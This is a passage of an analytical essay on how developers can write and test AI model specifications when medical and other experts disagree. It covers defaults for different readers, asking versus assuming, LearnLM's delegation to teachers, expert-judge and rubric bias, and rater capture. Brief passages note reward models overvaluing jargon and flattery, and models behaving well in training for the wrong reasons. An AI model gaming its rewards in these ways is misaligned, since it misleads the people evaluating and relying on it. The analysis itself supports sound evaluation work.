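Both doctors would agree that the calf explanation should recommend a scan today, explain why a clot is dangerous and use plain words. A clause with only those requirements would require the model to include everything both doctors consider essential, without favoring either doctor where they disagree.

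This common floor shrinks as the developer asks more experts. Suppose each expert accepts a sensible requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts would both accept 81% of such requirements, ten would all accept about 35% ($0.9^{10}$), and thirty would all accept about 4%. Real experts' views are correlated, so the floor would shrink more slowly than this, but a large panel could still eliminate most of what its members believe. Keeping any requirement that at least 80% of the experts accept avoids this problem, but it overrides the objections of the rest.

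Experts can also agree by choosing vague wording. The Chinese lawyers agreed that an answer's depth should match the question's complexity, which leaves each of them free to decide what depth that is. In its March 2026 account of how it writes the spec, OpenAI argues that a spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". Its practical test is whether one person can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether the answer complies. "State the main uncertainty" fails that test because the two doctors read the same sentence about a strained muscle and gave it different marks.

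A floor is a good way to start a clause, but it is rarely enough on its own. Even a precise floor leaves out the disputed content, and the model will learn something about that content anyway.

### Rules for different readers

If the doctors disagree because one pictures the woman at home and the other pictures a nurse at the hospital, the developer can write a rule for each reader and satisfy both.

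The model then has to work out who is reading, and guessing can do worse than writing for laypeople every time. Suppose 10% of the people who ask about swollen calves are clinicians. If the model always writes for laypeople, 10% of readers get the wrong version. If it guesses who is reading and is right 85% of the time, 15% do.

The mistakes also differ in how much they cost. A nurse who gets a lay explanation loses a few seconds, while a layperson who gets clinical shorthand may not realise that she has to go out tonight. Let $P$ be the probability that the reader is a clinician, given everything in the conversation. Let $N$ be the cost of giving a clinician the lay version and $L$ the cost of giving a layperson the clinical version. The clinical version is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

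$$(1-P)\,L < P\,N \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{L}{L+N}$$

If misjudging the reader harms a layperson nine times as much as an expert, the model should switch from a lay explanation to an expert one only when it is more than 90% sure the reader is an expert. A sensible rule would therefore name a default reader and list the evidence that justifies switching, such as a deployer's statement that all users are nurses.

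OpenAI's October 2026 spec has several new pages on using context like this. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them as saying that the model should use what it knows about a person to adjust its answer, without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. For example, a user who discussed ward schedules last month may well be a nurse, but tonight she may be asking because she is frightened for a parent.

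Each added condition also multiplies the number of cases. Four kinds of reader, three purposes and two levels of urgency make 24 combinations, and the experts could disagree within each one. I suspect that people could write examples for and check at most about two or three exceptions to a default.

### Asking for the missing fact

Physicians disagreed about twice as often on HealthBench cases with missing information, so having the model ask for that information could help. In the October 2025 spec, OpenAI told the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. In most cases, the model should attempt an answer and mention what further information would help. For example, if a user asks about colleges in "Rochester", it should assume they mean the city in New York and invite a correction. If a user asks about a blurry photo of a pill bottle,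 it should ask for the name of the drug.

A third possibility is to cover both cases in one answer, with a sentence like "If you are also short of breath, call an ambulance." Suppose the model's assumption is wrong with probability $p$, and a wrong assumption does harm $L$. A question costs every reader $c$. A sentence covering the other case costs every reader $s$, and a fraction $f$ of the people who need it notice it and act on it. The average costs are:

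| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Assume | $pL$ |
| Ask | $c$ |
| Cover both cases | $s + (1-f)\,pL$ |

Let the bother of answering one question count as 1 unit of loss. If $p$ is 0.05 and $L$ is 100, assuming has an expected loss of 5 units and asking has a loss of 1. Suppose the extra sentence adds a loss of 0.5 and 95% of those who need it act on it. Covering both cases then has an expected loss of 0.75 and is the best policy. If only 80% act on it, the expected loss rises to 1.5, and asking is better.

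For the swollen calf, covering both cases looks right, because it takes only one sentence about breathlessness and the user doesn't have to answer a question first. For the parent who asked about paracetamol, the model should ask for the child's age and weight, because the dose depends on both and a full answer would be a long table that a tired parent could misread.

Asking a question is much riskier if the reader might close the app without answering. When the symptoms could be urgent, the model should give the urgent advice before asking anything.

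A clause such as "ask for more information when necessary" would leave experts disagreeing about when it is necessary. HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often about whether a response had sought the context it needed than about emergency referrals or hedging. It's better to have the experts name the facts that would change what the reader should do and write those into the clause, as in "ask the child's age before giving a dose", which leaves much less room for disagreement.

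### How LearnLM let teachers decide

Google's LearnLM team (2024) decided that teachers and developers should specify suitable tutoring behaviour, after its own attempt to define good teaching produced conflicting criteria. Following its first report in May 2024, the team heard from schools, technology companies and government agencies, and held more than 20 follow-up interviews. *LearnLM* concludes that ideal tutoring is "prohibitively difficult to define". Suitable behaviour varies by age, subject, language, culture and product, and what suits one classroom may contradict what suits another.

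This required different training data. Each example conversation now began with an instruction describing the teaching in it, such as not to reveal the answer. The instructions had to be specific. Vague ones were counterproductive because they didn't help the model predict what the tutor would write next, so it learned to ignore them.

The team then had raters compare the model's replies by how well they followed the instruction. It trained a reward model on those judgements and used reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. After this, the model followed the instruction significantly better than it had with the example conversations alone.

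I find the change to the raters' question most useful. Two teachers may never agree about whether a tutor should withhold the answer from a struggling student, but they can easily agree about whether the tutor followed an instruction to withhold it. The teacher who wrote the instruction has already settled the content disagreement, so only application disagreement remains, and how much remains depends on the instruction. The team distinguishes hard constraints like "do not reveal the answer" from soft ones like "use a motivating tone", and raters of Google's earlier tutor had agreed hardly better than chance about motivation.

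To evaluate the result, the team wrote 49 scenarios in which educators played students. The educators held 2,360 conversations with LearnLM and its competitors, all of which received the same instructions. Other experts then compared the conversations in pairs, usually three experts to a pair. On average they preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31% on the team's measure of preference strength, to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13% and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%, though all of these models are now long out of date.

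The main question in the comparison was which tutor "demonstrated better tutoring". The team had removed its own definition of good teaching from the training, but the experts applied their own definitions in the evaluation. No real students took part, so the experts' preferences can't show that anyone learned more.

Google has since built the method into its main models, beginning with Gemini 2.0. In 2025 it ran an exploratory trial with the mathematics platform Eedi and 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Human tutors supervised LearnLM and could rewrite any message before the pupil saw it. They sent 76% of its drafts with at most a character or two changed. Pupils taught this way solved 66% of the new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had only a human tutor. These outcomes are encouraging, but the supervising tutors still decided what counted as good teaching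 in each message.

### Who should get to choose?

Delegation suits teaching because a teacher knows the class, has the authority to decide how to teach it, and sees whether the lesson worked. The woman with the swollen calf has nobody like that. The company behind her app may want to keep her using it or protect itself from lawsuits, and she has probably never thought about how she would like someone to explain a blood clot.

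So a spec that delegates also has to limit what others can change. OpenAI does this with levels of authority. Nobody can override the hard safety rules, but developers and users can override defaults. The model may adjust some defaults, like tone, in response to subtle cues. Others, like truthfulness, change only on explicit instruction because, OpenAI says, a shift in factual stance should be visible to everyone. In the October 2025 version of its spec, developers could override the rule on medical and legal advice, but users couldn't. A hospital could therefore have let its clinicians receive more definitive advice, while a patient using the general chatbot could not have turned the rule off.

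The same division works for explanations. A deployer could set the length, vocabulary and order of the calf explanation but not remove the advice to get a scan today.

A developer that lets users choose a style doesn't have to impose one doctor's style on everybody. But it still has to choose whose style is the default, and most people will read that style because they will never change the setting.

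### Telling the reader that experts differ

Work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build models that serve people with conflicting values, offers two alternatives to steering. In a 2024 roadmap for the field, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues call a model "Overton pluralistic" if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and "distributionally pluralistic" if it gives each answer about as often as a given population does.

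The distributional version makes sense for a model that simulates a survey, but if it were a rule for explanations, chance would decide what each reader is told. If 60% of doctors would mention the strained muscle, the model would mention it to six women out of ten, and the other four would read something different for reasons unrelated to their symptoms.

Presenting the range of answers works better, at least when experts disagree about medicine. If the scan finds a small clot below the knee, some doctors would prescribe blood thinners and others would repeat the scan a week later. The woman has to decide with her doctor, and she is better off knowing that she has a choice. The explanation should also tell her which factors matter, such as her risk of bleeding, because "experts disagree" alone would worry her without helping her decide.

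Disclosing a disagreement helps much less when the disagreement is about communication. A model can't resolve the dispute over whether to mention the strained muscle by writing "some doctors would rather not tell you that this may be a strained muscle", because that sentence already mentions it, as the family doctor wanted. And few readers would want to hear about a dispute over the order of paragraphs.

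Presenting expert disagreement can also make a fringe view look respectable. In its October 2025 spec, OpenAI told the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and to avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. A developer therefore needs to know how many experts hold each view. Nearly all HealthBench cases had only two graders, too few to show this.

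### Leaving it to the model

No rule can anticipate every case, and a capable model may handle an unusual reader better than a rule would. OpenAI's recent changes seem to reflect this view, at least for style. In March 2026, OpenAI said it had written some rules only because earlier models couldn't reliably work out the right behaviour themselves. By its August 2026 update, it had removed guidance for models that didn't reason before answering, and in October it retired much of the rest of its style guidance.

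This is fine as long as the retired rules were about style, but Mowshowitz doubts that they all were. One of the passages that OpenAI cut or shrank was headed "Love humanity", and Mowshowitz objects that this was a value and that calling it style made it easier to remove. Something similar could happen with explanations. The two doctors disagree about mentioning a harmless possible cause because one gives more weight to the woman's fear and the other to the chance that she stays at home, but their disagreement looks like one about tone.

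OpenAI itself gave the main argument against relying on judgement for such questions. In March it wrote that better reasoning helps where an answer is right or wrong, but that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". People also need a public rule to argue about. If the only instruction is to be helpful and safe, the way the model weighs fear against delay isn't written down, so nobody outside the company can object to it. The new spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, also warns against paternalism in a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants.

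A developer can reduce the problem by stating the aim and leaving only the means to the model. An instruction such as "Help the reader get a scan today without frightening them more than that requires" still calls for judgement, but it makes clear to the model and the public that the scan comes first.

### Votes and consensus panels

The last option is to have the experts settle the disagreement among themselves. A simple vote is quick but can produce paradoxes, and appointing one expert to decide is quicker still. Medical guideline groups often prefer the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. This repeats, usually for two or three rounds, until enough of them agree or their answers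 stop changing.

Delphi works best when one expert knows something the others don't. The family doctor might write in the first round that the nearest hospital does no ultrasound scans after 6 p.m. The emergency physician might then agree that the explanation should tell people where to go in the evening. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior doctor can make that point without contradicting a professor in front of colleagues.

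Experts who see the group's answers can move towards the middle because they are persuaded or simply because they know where the middle is, and the final numbers look the same either way. The organiser should keep the first-round answers and ask anyone who changes their mind to write down why. If most experts moved without giving a reason, the consensus is probably weaker than it looks.

A panel can also reach consensus by making the wording vaguer, as with the shared floor. But OpenAI reports that in its internal work, people could often reach real agreement once they had written down the tradeoffs precisely. Those people were colleagues who had to release a document together, unlike two doctors on a panel. Still, their experience suggests that the organiser could use the first round to ask how many extra frightened readers would be worth one more person scanned, rather than whether explanations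 should be reassuring.

### Choosing by cause

The cause of the disagreement narrows these options down:

| Why the experts differ | What to put in the spec | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Name the fact, and have the model ask for it or cover both cases | Readers who leave before answering |
| They picture different readers or purposes | A default reader and a few exceptions | Models that guess the reader wrongly |
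| They have different thresholds | Borderline examples, marked as acceptable or not | Examples that are too easy |
| They have different values | A choice for the reader or deployer, or disclosure | Readers who never choose |
| The same expert varies from day to day | Nothing; average repeated ratings instead | Settled differences that look like noise |

It is easy to choose the wrong examples to illustrate a threshold. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 spec is that several principles already settle many of its new examples, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in a hard case. An example is useful when one expert would pass it and another would fail it. For "state the main uncertainty", that could be the sentence "this may still turn out to be a strained muscle", together with the developer's decision on whether it is enough.

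When experts hold different values and the reader can't sensibly choose between them, the developer has to. It can at least record which view it chose and why, so that someone can object later.

Because most disagreements have more than one cause, a clause in the specification may need more than one part. In the earlier worked example, two experts disagreed about roughly 25 of 100 explanations. Naming the intended reader resolved about 15 disagreements, and the other 10 or so would need another remedy.

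### Verdict first or reasoning first?

Suppose the medical experts advising a developer disagree about how to order an answer. Some want the recommendation first, because many people stop reading early. Others want the reasoning first, so that readers can weigh the evidence before they see the conclusion.

Older models made fewer mistakes when they wrote out their reasoning before the answer, so OpenAI accepted that order for difficult problems. Current models reason before they start writing to the user, so the order of the text can now depend entirely on the reader.

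The experts probably have different readers in mind, so the developer might begin with a default and one exception:

> When someone describes symptoms and asks what to do, give the recommended action and how soon to take it, then the main reason, then the main uncertainty. If the person is practising clinical reasoning, give the findings and the reasoning before the conclusion. Deployers and users may change the order but may not remove the action, the reason or the uncertainty.

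The woman with the swollen calf is the easiest reader to write for. She learns in the first line that she needs a scan today, so she gets the advice even if she stops before the explanation.

The next reader types: "Woman, 34, ten-hour flight, one swollen calf. Next step?" This reader might be a medical student revising for an exam, for whom an immediate answer would spoil the exercise, or a junior doctor with a patient in the next room. The clause doesn't specify which to assume. The developer should add: "If the patient may be real, treat them as real," because a doctor who has to read four paragraphs before the answer loses time with a patient, while a student who gets the answer too early loses only one practice question. A medical school can still have the answer come later for its own students, as a teacher does with LearnLM.

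The third reader is a man whose family doctor told him yesterday that he had pulled a muscle. His calf is now more swollen, and he asks whether he should wait. Under the clause, the model opens with advice to get a scan today, which contradicts a doctor who has examined him. The experts who prefer reasoning first could fairly object that he has no reason yet to believe a chatbot over his doctor, and that he might close the app. Perhaps the answer should begin with what has changed since yesterday. The experts who prefer the verdict first would reply that someone looking for permission to wait won't read to the end.

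Both sides want him to get the scan, so this part of the dispute is about facts. The developer could give each version to several hundred people in his position and count how many would get the scan. Until then, I'd keep the recommendation first for him too, to avoid adding an exception based on a guess, but the spec should mark this choice as provisional.

The test also exposes a weakness unrelated to order. All three answers must contain "the main uncertainty", but the clause still doesn't define it. For this case the experts could agree on a sentence such as "only the scan can show whether this is a clot". Both doctors might accept it because it neither gives her an excuse to stay at home nor implies that she certainly has a clot.

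### Will anyone follow the clause?

In experiments with 194 developers, participants often ignored a written policy on how to explain an AI system. A model developer should therefore expect that some companies building on its model will never read the specification's clause on explanations, or will read it and write something else. This is another reason to put the essential requirements at a level those companies can't override.

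Models don't reliably follow written rules either. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's spec, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one about professional advice. The two documents make different demands, so the averages don't show which model behaves better. Those models are old, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported broad improvement across its newer ones on a public set of tests that covers as much of the spec as possible, but acknowledged that they still didn't fully match it. OpenAI usually writes the spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, training can miss rare situations, and a model can behave well in training for the wrong reasons.

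A developer can enforce the clause by testing for it and training against the failures. An automated grader can easily check whether the recommendation comes first, but checking whether the answer states the main uncertainty takes medical judgement. A developer that enforces only what is easy to check will therefore mostly enforce the order.

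## How does one expert's style get built into a model?

If most of a model's training material reflects the family doctor's taste in length and tone, the woman with the swollen calf will get a short, calm answer, and so will everyone else who asks. This can happen without anyone at the company choosing it, and it may go unnoticed.

### Where style ends and substance begins

An explanation's style is its order, length, tone and hedging, and its substance is the facts, risks and alternatives it includes. "Get a scan today, because this could be a clot" and "This could be a clot, so get a scan today" have the same substance in a different order.

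A developer that wants one expert to set the style and several to settle the substance has to separate the two. Hedging is the hardest case because a small change in wording can change what the reader does. A patient might stay home after reading "This is probably a strained muscle" but see a doctor after reading "This may be a strained muscle." Length is also difficult, because someone who cuts an explanation from 200 words to 60 will usually drop a risk or an alternative.

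One workable rule is to treat a difference as substance if it changes what readers believe or do. By that rule, much of what the two doctors call tone is substance, though only a reader test could show how much.

Researchers differ on what counts as style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features that automated graders may overvalue: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Lists are clearly a matter of style, but vagueness can also remove facts. In the paper's example, a sentence saying that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes becomes "exercise helps with weight".

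### Four routes into the model

One expert's style enters a model most directly through a rubric with a single author. In *XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks from ByteDance, the expert who contributes a task also supplies a reference answer. A language model drafts a rubric from both, and the contributor or another expert completes it. At least one more expert then checks each criterion for accuracy, clarity and weight. This review should catch mistakes, but experts tend to accept more criteria than they would write, so the rubric probably still reflects the contributor's idea of a good answer. ByteDance limits each expert to three tasks, so no one person shapes the whole collection.

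A developer can also train on a small set of ideal answers or carefully chosen examples. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that experts can concentrate the training signal in a few high-quality examples, partly because they capture distinctions that are hard to control in machine-written rubrics. If so, relying on a few examples also gives each expert's habits more weight. Examples can also carry preferences that nobody has put into words, and the research on 42 kinds of choice suggests written criteria miss some of these.

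The resulting change in style can be large. In the small training run in *Autorubric*, the average rubric score on test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733 (a token is a word or part of one). Some criteria may have called for brevity, or shorter answers may have broken fewer instructions. A developer who looked only at the score would have seen a modest improvement and missed how much shorter the answers had become.

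The third route is an LLM judge that a developer tunes to one expert's labels. Hamel Husain, an AI evaluation consultant, describes a case in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* on hamel.dev. The software company Honeycomb had a tool that turned plain-English requests into database queries. Phillip Carter, the company's expert, marked queries as good or bad and wrote a critique of each. Husain put some of the critiques into the judge's prompt, compared the judge's marks with Carter's, and revised the prompt. After three rounds, the judge agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time. About half the queries were bad, so the kappa was roughly 0.8.

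That figure measures how well the judge imitates Carter. Suppose a medical judge agrees with one physician 90% of the time, and that physician agrees with a colleague 77.5% of the time, the rate in HealthBench. If the judge's departures from the physician are unrelated to the colleague's, the judge agrees with the colleague about 72% of the time:

$$0.90 \times 0.775 + 0.10 \times 0.225 = 0.72$$

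A developer who checks the judge only against the first physician will report 90%.

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises that thirty good labels from a domain expert are far better than 300 from non-experts. This is an argument for expertise, but the thirty labels could come from several experts, such as five who provide six each.

Finally, a panel can have many members and still represent one school of thought. About 61% of the contributors to *XpertBench* are affiliated with leading Chinese research institutions or specialised universities. Their affiliations are no reason to doubt their knowledge, but people who trained in similar places may share ideas about how a legal memo should open or how bluntly a doctor should speak. A developer who sees them agree could mistake a local convention for a professional standard.

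### How training repeats a small preference

A doctor who slightly prefers short explanations gives them to her own patients, and the doctor in the next room may give long ones. A model trained on the first doctor's preference gives short explanations to everyone who uses it.

Training can also make the preference stronger. Developers often reward a model for high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose the model writes a share $q$ of its answers in a certain style, and that style earns $\Delta$ more points on average, with the scores otherwise distributed alike. If training fully optimises this objective, the new share $q'$ satisfies:

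$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In the rubric for the swollen calf, "use plain words" was an optional criterion worth 0.3 of 2.7 points, or 0.11 of the total score. If half the model's answers used plain words before training and $\beta$ is 0.05, about 90% would use them afterwards. With a weaker penalty of 0.02, more than 99% would. The expert who labelled the criterion "optional" probably intended a smaller effect.

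A rubric can also reward the same preference more than once. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit answers to HealthBench questions, with each edit meant to meet one criterion the answer had failed. For 29% of the physicians' criteria, the edit also made the answer pass at least one other criterion in the same rubric, although the model hadn't seen the others. If a rubric author who cares about reassurance writes three criteria that a single calming sentence satisfies, an answer with that sentence earns the points for all three.

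*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during labelling carry over into the reward model and the model trained with it. If they do, a doctor's impatience while labelling at the end of a night shift would affect readers long after it had passed.

### Models that learned the annotator

The older evidence comes from a 2019 study of crowd workers, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* Geva, Goldberg and Berant examined three datasets for testing language understanding, in which a few workers had written most of the examples. They trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, and found that it could often recognise who had written an example. In one dataset, a single worker had written 24% of the examples, and the model identified that worker's writing with an F1 score of 0.8 out of 1.

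Geva and colleagues then tested the model on workers whose examples it had never seen. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points compared with a random split of the same size. To check whether the new workers had just written harder questions, the researchers moved a small part of a prolific worker's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of that worker's examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the worker's habits. In MNLI, the largest dataset, with 380 workers, the same step made little difference.

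These workers wrote questions rather than graded explanations, and current models are far more capable than BERT. The study is therefore best read as proof that a model can learn a person's habits along with the task, and as a sign that having many contributors helps.

In a sample of 2,500 pairs of responses used to train reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. They then made new pairs of answers that differed mainly in the amount of jargon. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon much more often than people did, and their choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features studied, the amount of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' choices (0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

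Training did not necessarily turn 54% into something much larger. The people who judged the new pairs were online workers in the United States and Britain, and the people behind the training data may have had different tastes. The reward models may also have inherited a bias towards jargon from the language models they started as. Lists show why the comparison with people matters. The reward models and the people both strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs.

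A model's style can spread to its users' writing. In 2023, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote alone, with help from an ordinary language model, and with help from a version trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained version made different people's essays significantly more alike. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American styles. Neither experiment traced the style to a particular expert. But both suggest that a model's default style can change what people regard as normal writing, and those people may include the experts a developer consults next.

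### How T-FIX turned expert reasoning into criteria

T-FIX, the benchmark that tests whether explanations rely on the factors an expert would use, shows how personal taste can enter a careful procedure. It covers seven datasets in cosmology, psychology and medicine. For each, Havaldar and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model survey the literature and draft a list of criteria. A specialist then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and refined the list until it reflected a consensus that peers would accept.

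In the 2025 version, one specialist checked each list, and all seven worked at American universities or hospitals. The March 2026 revision has ten experts for the seven datasets. Unless some of them worked on several datasets, at least four lists still had only one expert. The paper describes no procedure for handling dissent. Where only one expert checked a list, there was no one to disagree, and the "consensus" is that expert's prediction of what colleagues would say.

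Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that several experts per list would have been better. They started from the literature to avoid depending on one person's view, and this probably worked for most of the content. The sepsis list, for example, includes age, blood pressure and lactate, which other clinicians would recognise.

The scoring is more open to question. A language model splits an explanation into separate claims. Because experts prefer succinct explanations, it then filters out claims that are speculative, unsupported or otherwise irrelevant. It marks each remaining claim as a complete match with a criterion (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). The score is the average across all claims, with the filtered ones counted as zeros. An explanation with four perfect claims therefore scores 1, but adding two claims that the filter rejects lowers the score to 4/6, or 0.67.

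On average, 28% of claims fail the filter, so the preference for brevity matters. The penalty makes sense for padding, but if the benchmark included the calf explanation, the filter might reject "this may turn out to be a strained muscle" as speculation. The sentence the family doctor liked most would then lower the score.

The experts' comments on the results also include views that colleagues elsewhere might not share. The supernova expert held that ruling out other kinds of object doesn't justify a classification, but ruling out alternatives was one of the most common patterns in the explanations that German physicians wrote for loss of consciousness. We can't tell from one specialist's comments whether astronomy and medicine need different explanations or whether another astronomer would have accepted the argument.

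### The case for a single arbiter

Some professional evaluators of AI products would see little wrong with relying on one specialist. In *AI Evals* on hamel.dev, which draws on a course he teaches with Shreya Shankar, Husain advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" who has the last word on quality, though others can contribute. That expert might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts.

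The most obvious benefit of relying on one expert is speed, because a team that has to reconcile five opinions on every answer may never release anything. A single expert also gives the product a consistent standard. Methods that combine opinions involve hidden choices too. Averaging the two doctors' marks produced a three-way tie, and pooling comparisons can favor a compromise that few people ranked first. With a single arbiter, anyone who dislikes a decision at least knows whom to ask for the reason.

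Reviewing examples can also make the arbiter more consistent. Carter said that the judge's critiques showed him he had been treating some edge cases inconsistently. (This also means that some of the growing agreement may have come from Carter moving towards the judge.)

Husain allows that large organisations and those that work across cultures may need several annotators. The annotators should label examples independently, discuss their differences and add a rule or example to the rubric. If they still disagree, an expert decides and records why. The guide warns that its opinions are "not universal truths", and that whether a tone is appropriate depends on culture. It also suggests that a product which needs five experts to judge one interaction may be trying to do too much. A general-purpose chatbot is about as broad as a product can be, so the advice fits it badly.

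*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to tell when one annotator is enough. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about facts, or exercise authority over how the system should behave, for instance on behalf of the public. One arbiter is a natural choice for extending the designers' judgement, since the aim is to apply the company's standard consistently. But one person's view is weak evidence of what the medical profession thinks, and one person has little claim to decide for the public how much fear is worth causing to get one more person scanned.

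Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. For explanations, an arbiter could decide whether the recommendation comes before the reasons, especially if readers benefit from always finding it in the same place. A wider group should decide which risks the explanation mentions. A single arbiter is also reasonable when the product has one kind of user and mistakes show up quickly, as at Honeycomb, where people can run a query and see whether it returns what they wanted.

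### Testing for one person's style

Once the experts have written down their views separately, a developer can draft the norms from all of them, then redraft with each expert left out in turn. With five experts, this makes six drafts. If "keep it under 80 words" disappears only when the family doctor is left out, the rule depends on that doctor's view. It may still be a good rule, but the developer now knows to ask the other experts about it. Someone should also write the full draft twice to see how much the wording changes by chance.

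The same idea works for an LLM judge. Geva and colleagues recommend that test data come from different annotators than the training data, so a developer could tune the judge on four experts' labels and test it on the fifth's. But neither version can detect a habit that the whole panel shares. If all five doctors trained in the same city, the developer would need a sixth from somewhere else to detect a habit they all learned there.

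Another test is whether the model writes like the rubric's author. The model, the author and five equally qualified peers answer the same new questions. Readers who don't know who wrote what then pick the human answer closest in style to the model's. By chance, they would pick the author's one time in six. The developer should run the same comparison on the model as it was before training, because the author may already have written like a chatbot. Only a rise after training in how often readers pick the author's answer suggests that the model learned the author's style.

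A developer could use the method of Skalnes and colleagues to test whether one expert's rubric rewards things that another's doesn't. They edited answers to 105 HealthBench questions to satisfy rubrics written by language models, then graded the edited answers with physicians' rubrics. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics, the answers gained a net 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. Rubrics from two other models produced no detectable gain. Answers edited to fail the model-written rubrics, however, lost 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had met. The two kinds of rubric largely overlapped on what ruins an answer but hardly at all on what would improve it. Nobody has run this test with two physicians' rubrics. If the result were similar, training on one physician's rubric would mostly add things the other hadn't asked for.

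The most direct test is to restyle an answer while keeping its content fixed. Suppose a developer has tuned a judge to the family doctor's labels and takes 100 medical answers. It prepares four versions of each, with or without an important warning sign, in the family doctor's style or a peer's. The judge's average scores might be:

| | Family doctor's style | Peer's style |
|---|---|---|
| All warning signs | 0.84 | 0.74 |
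| One warning sign missing | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Mentioning the warning sign adds 0.12 to an answer's score, and using the family doctor's style adds 0.10. An answer in that style that omits the warning sign therefore scores almost as well as a complete answer in the peer's style. If the effect of style varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect is about 0.06 to 0.14, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

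Some of the 0.10 might be deserved, because the family doctor may write more clearly. The developer can have other doctors score the same versions without knowing whose style is whose. If the other doctors give the family doctor's style only 0.02 more, the remaining 0.08 is probably specific to the family doctor. An advantage of 0.10 would raise that style from half of the model's answers to about 88%, by the earlier formula with $\beta$ at 0.05.

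A language model that rewrites an answer to change its style may also drop a fact or add its own mannerisms. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer to add the stylistic feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that both versions contained the model's incidental changes. An expert should still check that the warnings survived. The test may be impossible for hedging, because changing "is probably" to "may be" changes the content.

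A developer that finds an unwanted preference can train against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse response had extra jargon, flattery or another of the five features, to teach the reward models not to favour those features. On average, the share of test pairs on which the models' preferences differed from people's fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the models had previously matched people's preferences, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Correcting for the family doctor's brevity could likewise produce a judge that favours long answers, so the developer should repeat the restyling test afterwards.

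## Should the experts who helped write the norms also judge the results?

Suppose the emergency physician and the family doctor spend three workshops helping a developer decide how its model should explain urgent symptoms. They settle on "only the scan can show whether this is a clot" as a way to state the main uncertainty, and the developer trains a new model on norms like that one. It now wants to know whether the explanations have improved. The two doctors are the obvious people to ask because they know the norms and are already under contract, but they will probably judge the new explanations to be better.

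Their answer is good evidence that the model does what they intended. It is much weaker evidence that they intended the right thing.

Rater capture is the bias that arises when evaluators favour explanations because they helped design them or learned the designers' criteria. The term doesn't appear to have a literature of its own, but researchers study parts of the problem as observer bias, researcher allegiance and the curse of knowledge. Rater capture resembles what economists call "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* (sarin and Bao) uses "capture" for a different problem, in which AI companies profit from the work of people who rate chatbots and give them little say over how the ratings are used.

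### How it could happen

People tend to like what they have made. The family doctor may have argued for an hour to get "only the scan can show" into the norms, and will be pleased to find the phrase in a new explanation.

The workshops also teach the doctors what to look for. The emergency physician used to check an explanation for warning signs and now checks it for the main uncertainty as well. This change alone could raise the marks the physician gives the new model, even if the physician takes no pride in the norm. An outside expert who learned the criteria from the developer's training slides could be influenced in the same way.

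After three workshops, the doctors also can't easily read the explanation as a newcomer would. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, people tapped the rhythm of well-known songs and predicted that listeners would recognise about half of them. The listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads. Similarly, the two doctors remember the discussion behind a ten-word sentence, but the woman with the swollen calf will read it without that background.

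Money and reputation may matter too. A doctor who will be named in the launch announcement, or who wants another contract, has a reason to hope that the new explanations win.

These causes need different remedies. Hiding which explanation is new should weaken the effects of pride and pay, as long as the doctors don't recognise their own norms in it. It won't make them forget the criteria or what a sentence was supposed to convey.

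### Assessors who know the treatment

In a direct test, experts who helped write the norms and independent experts would judge the same AI explanations. The best measurements of related biases come from medicine and psychology, and none involves AI explanations.

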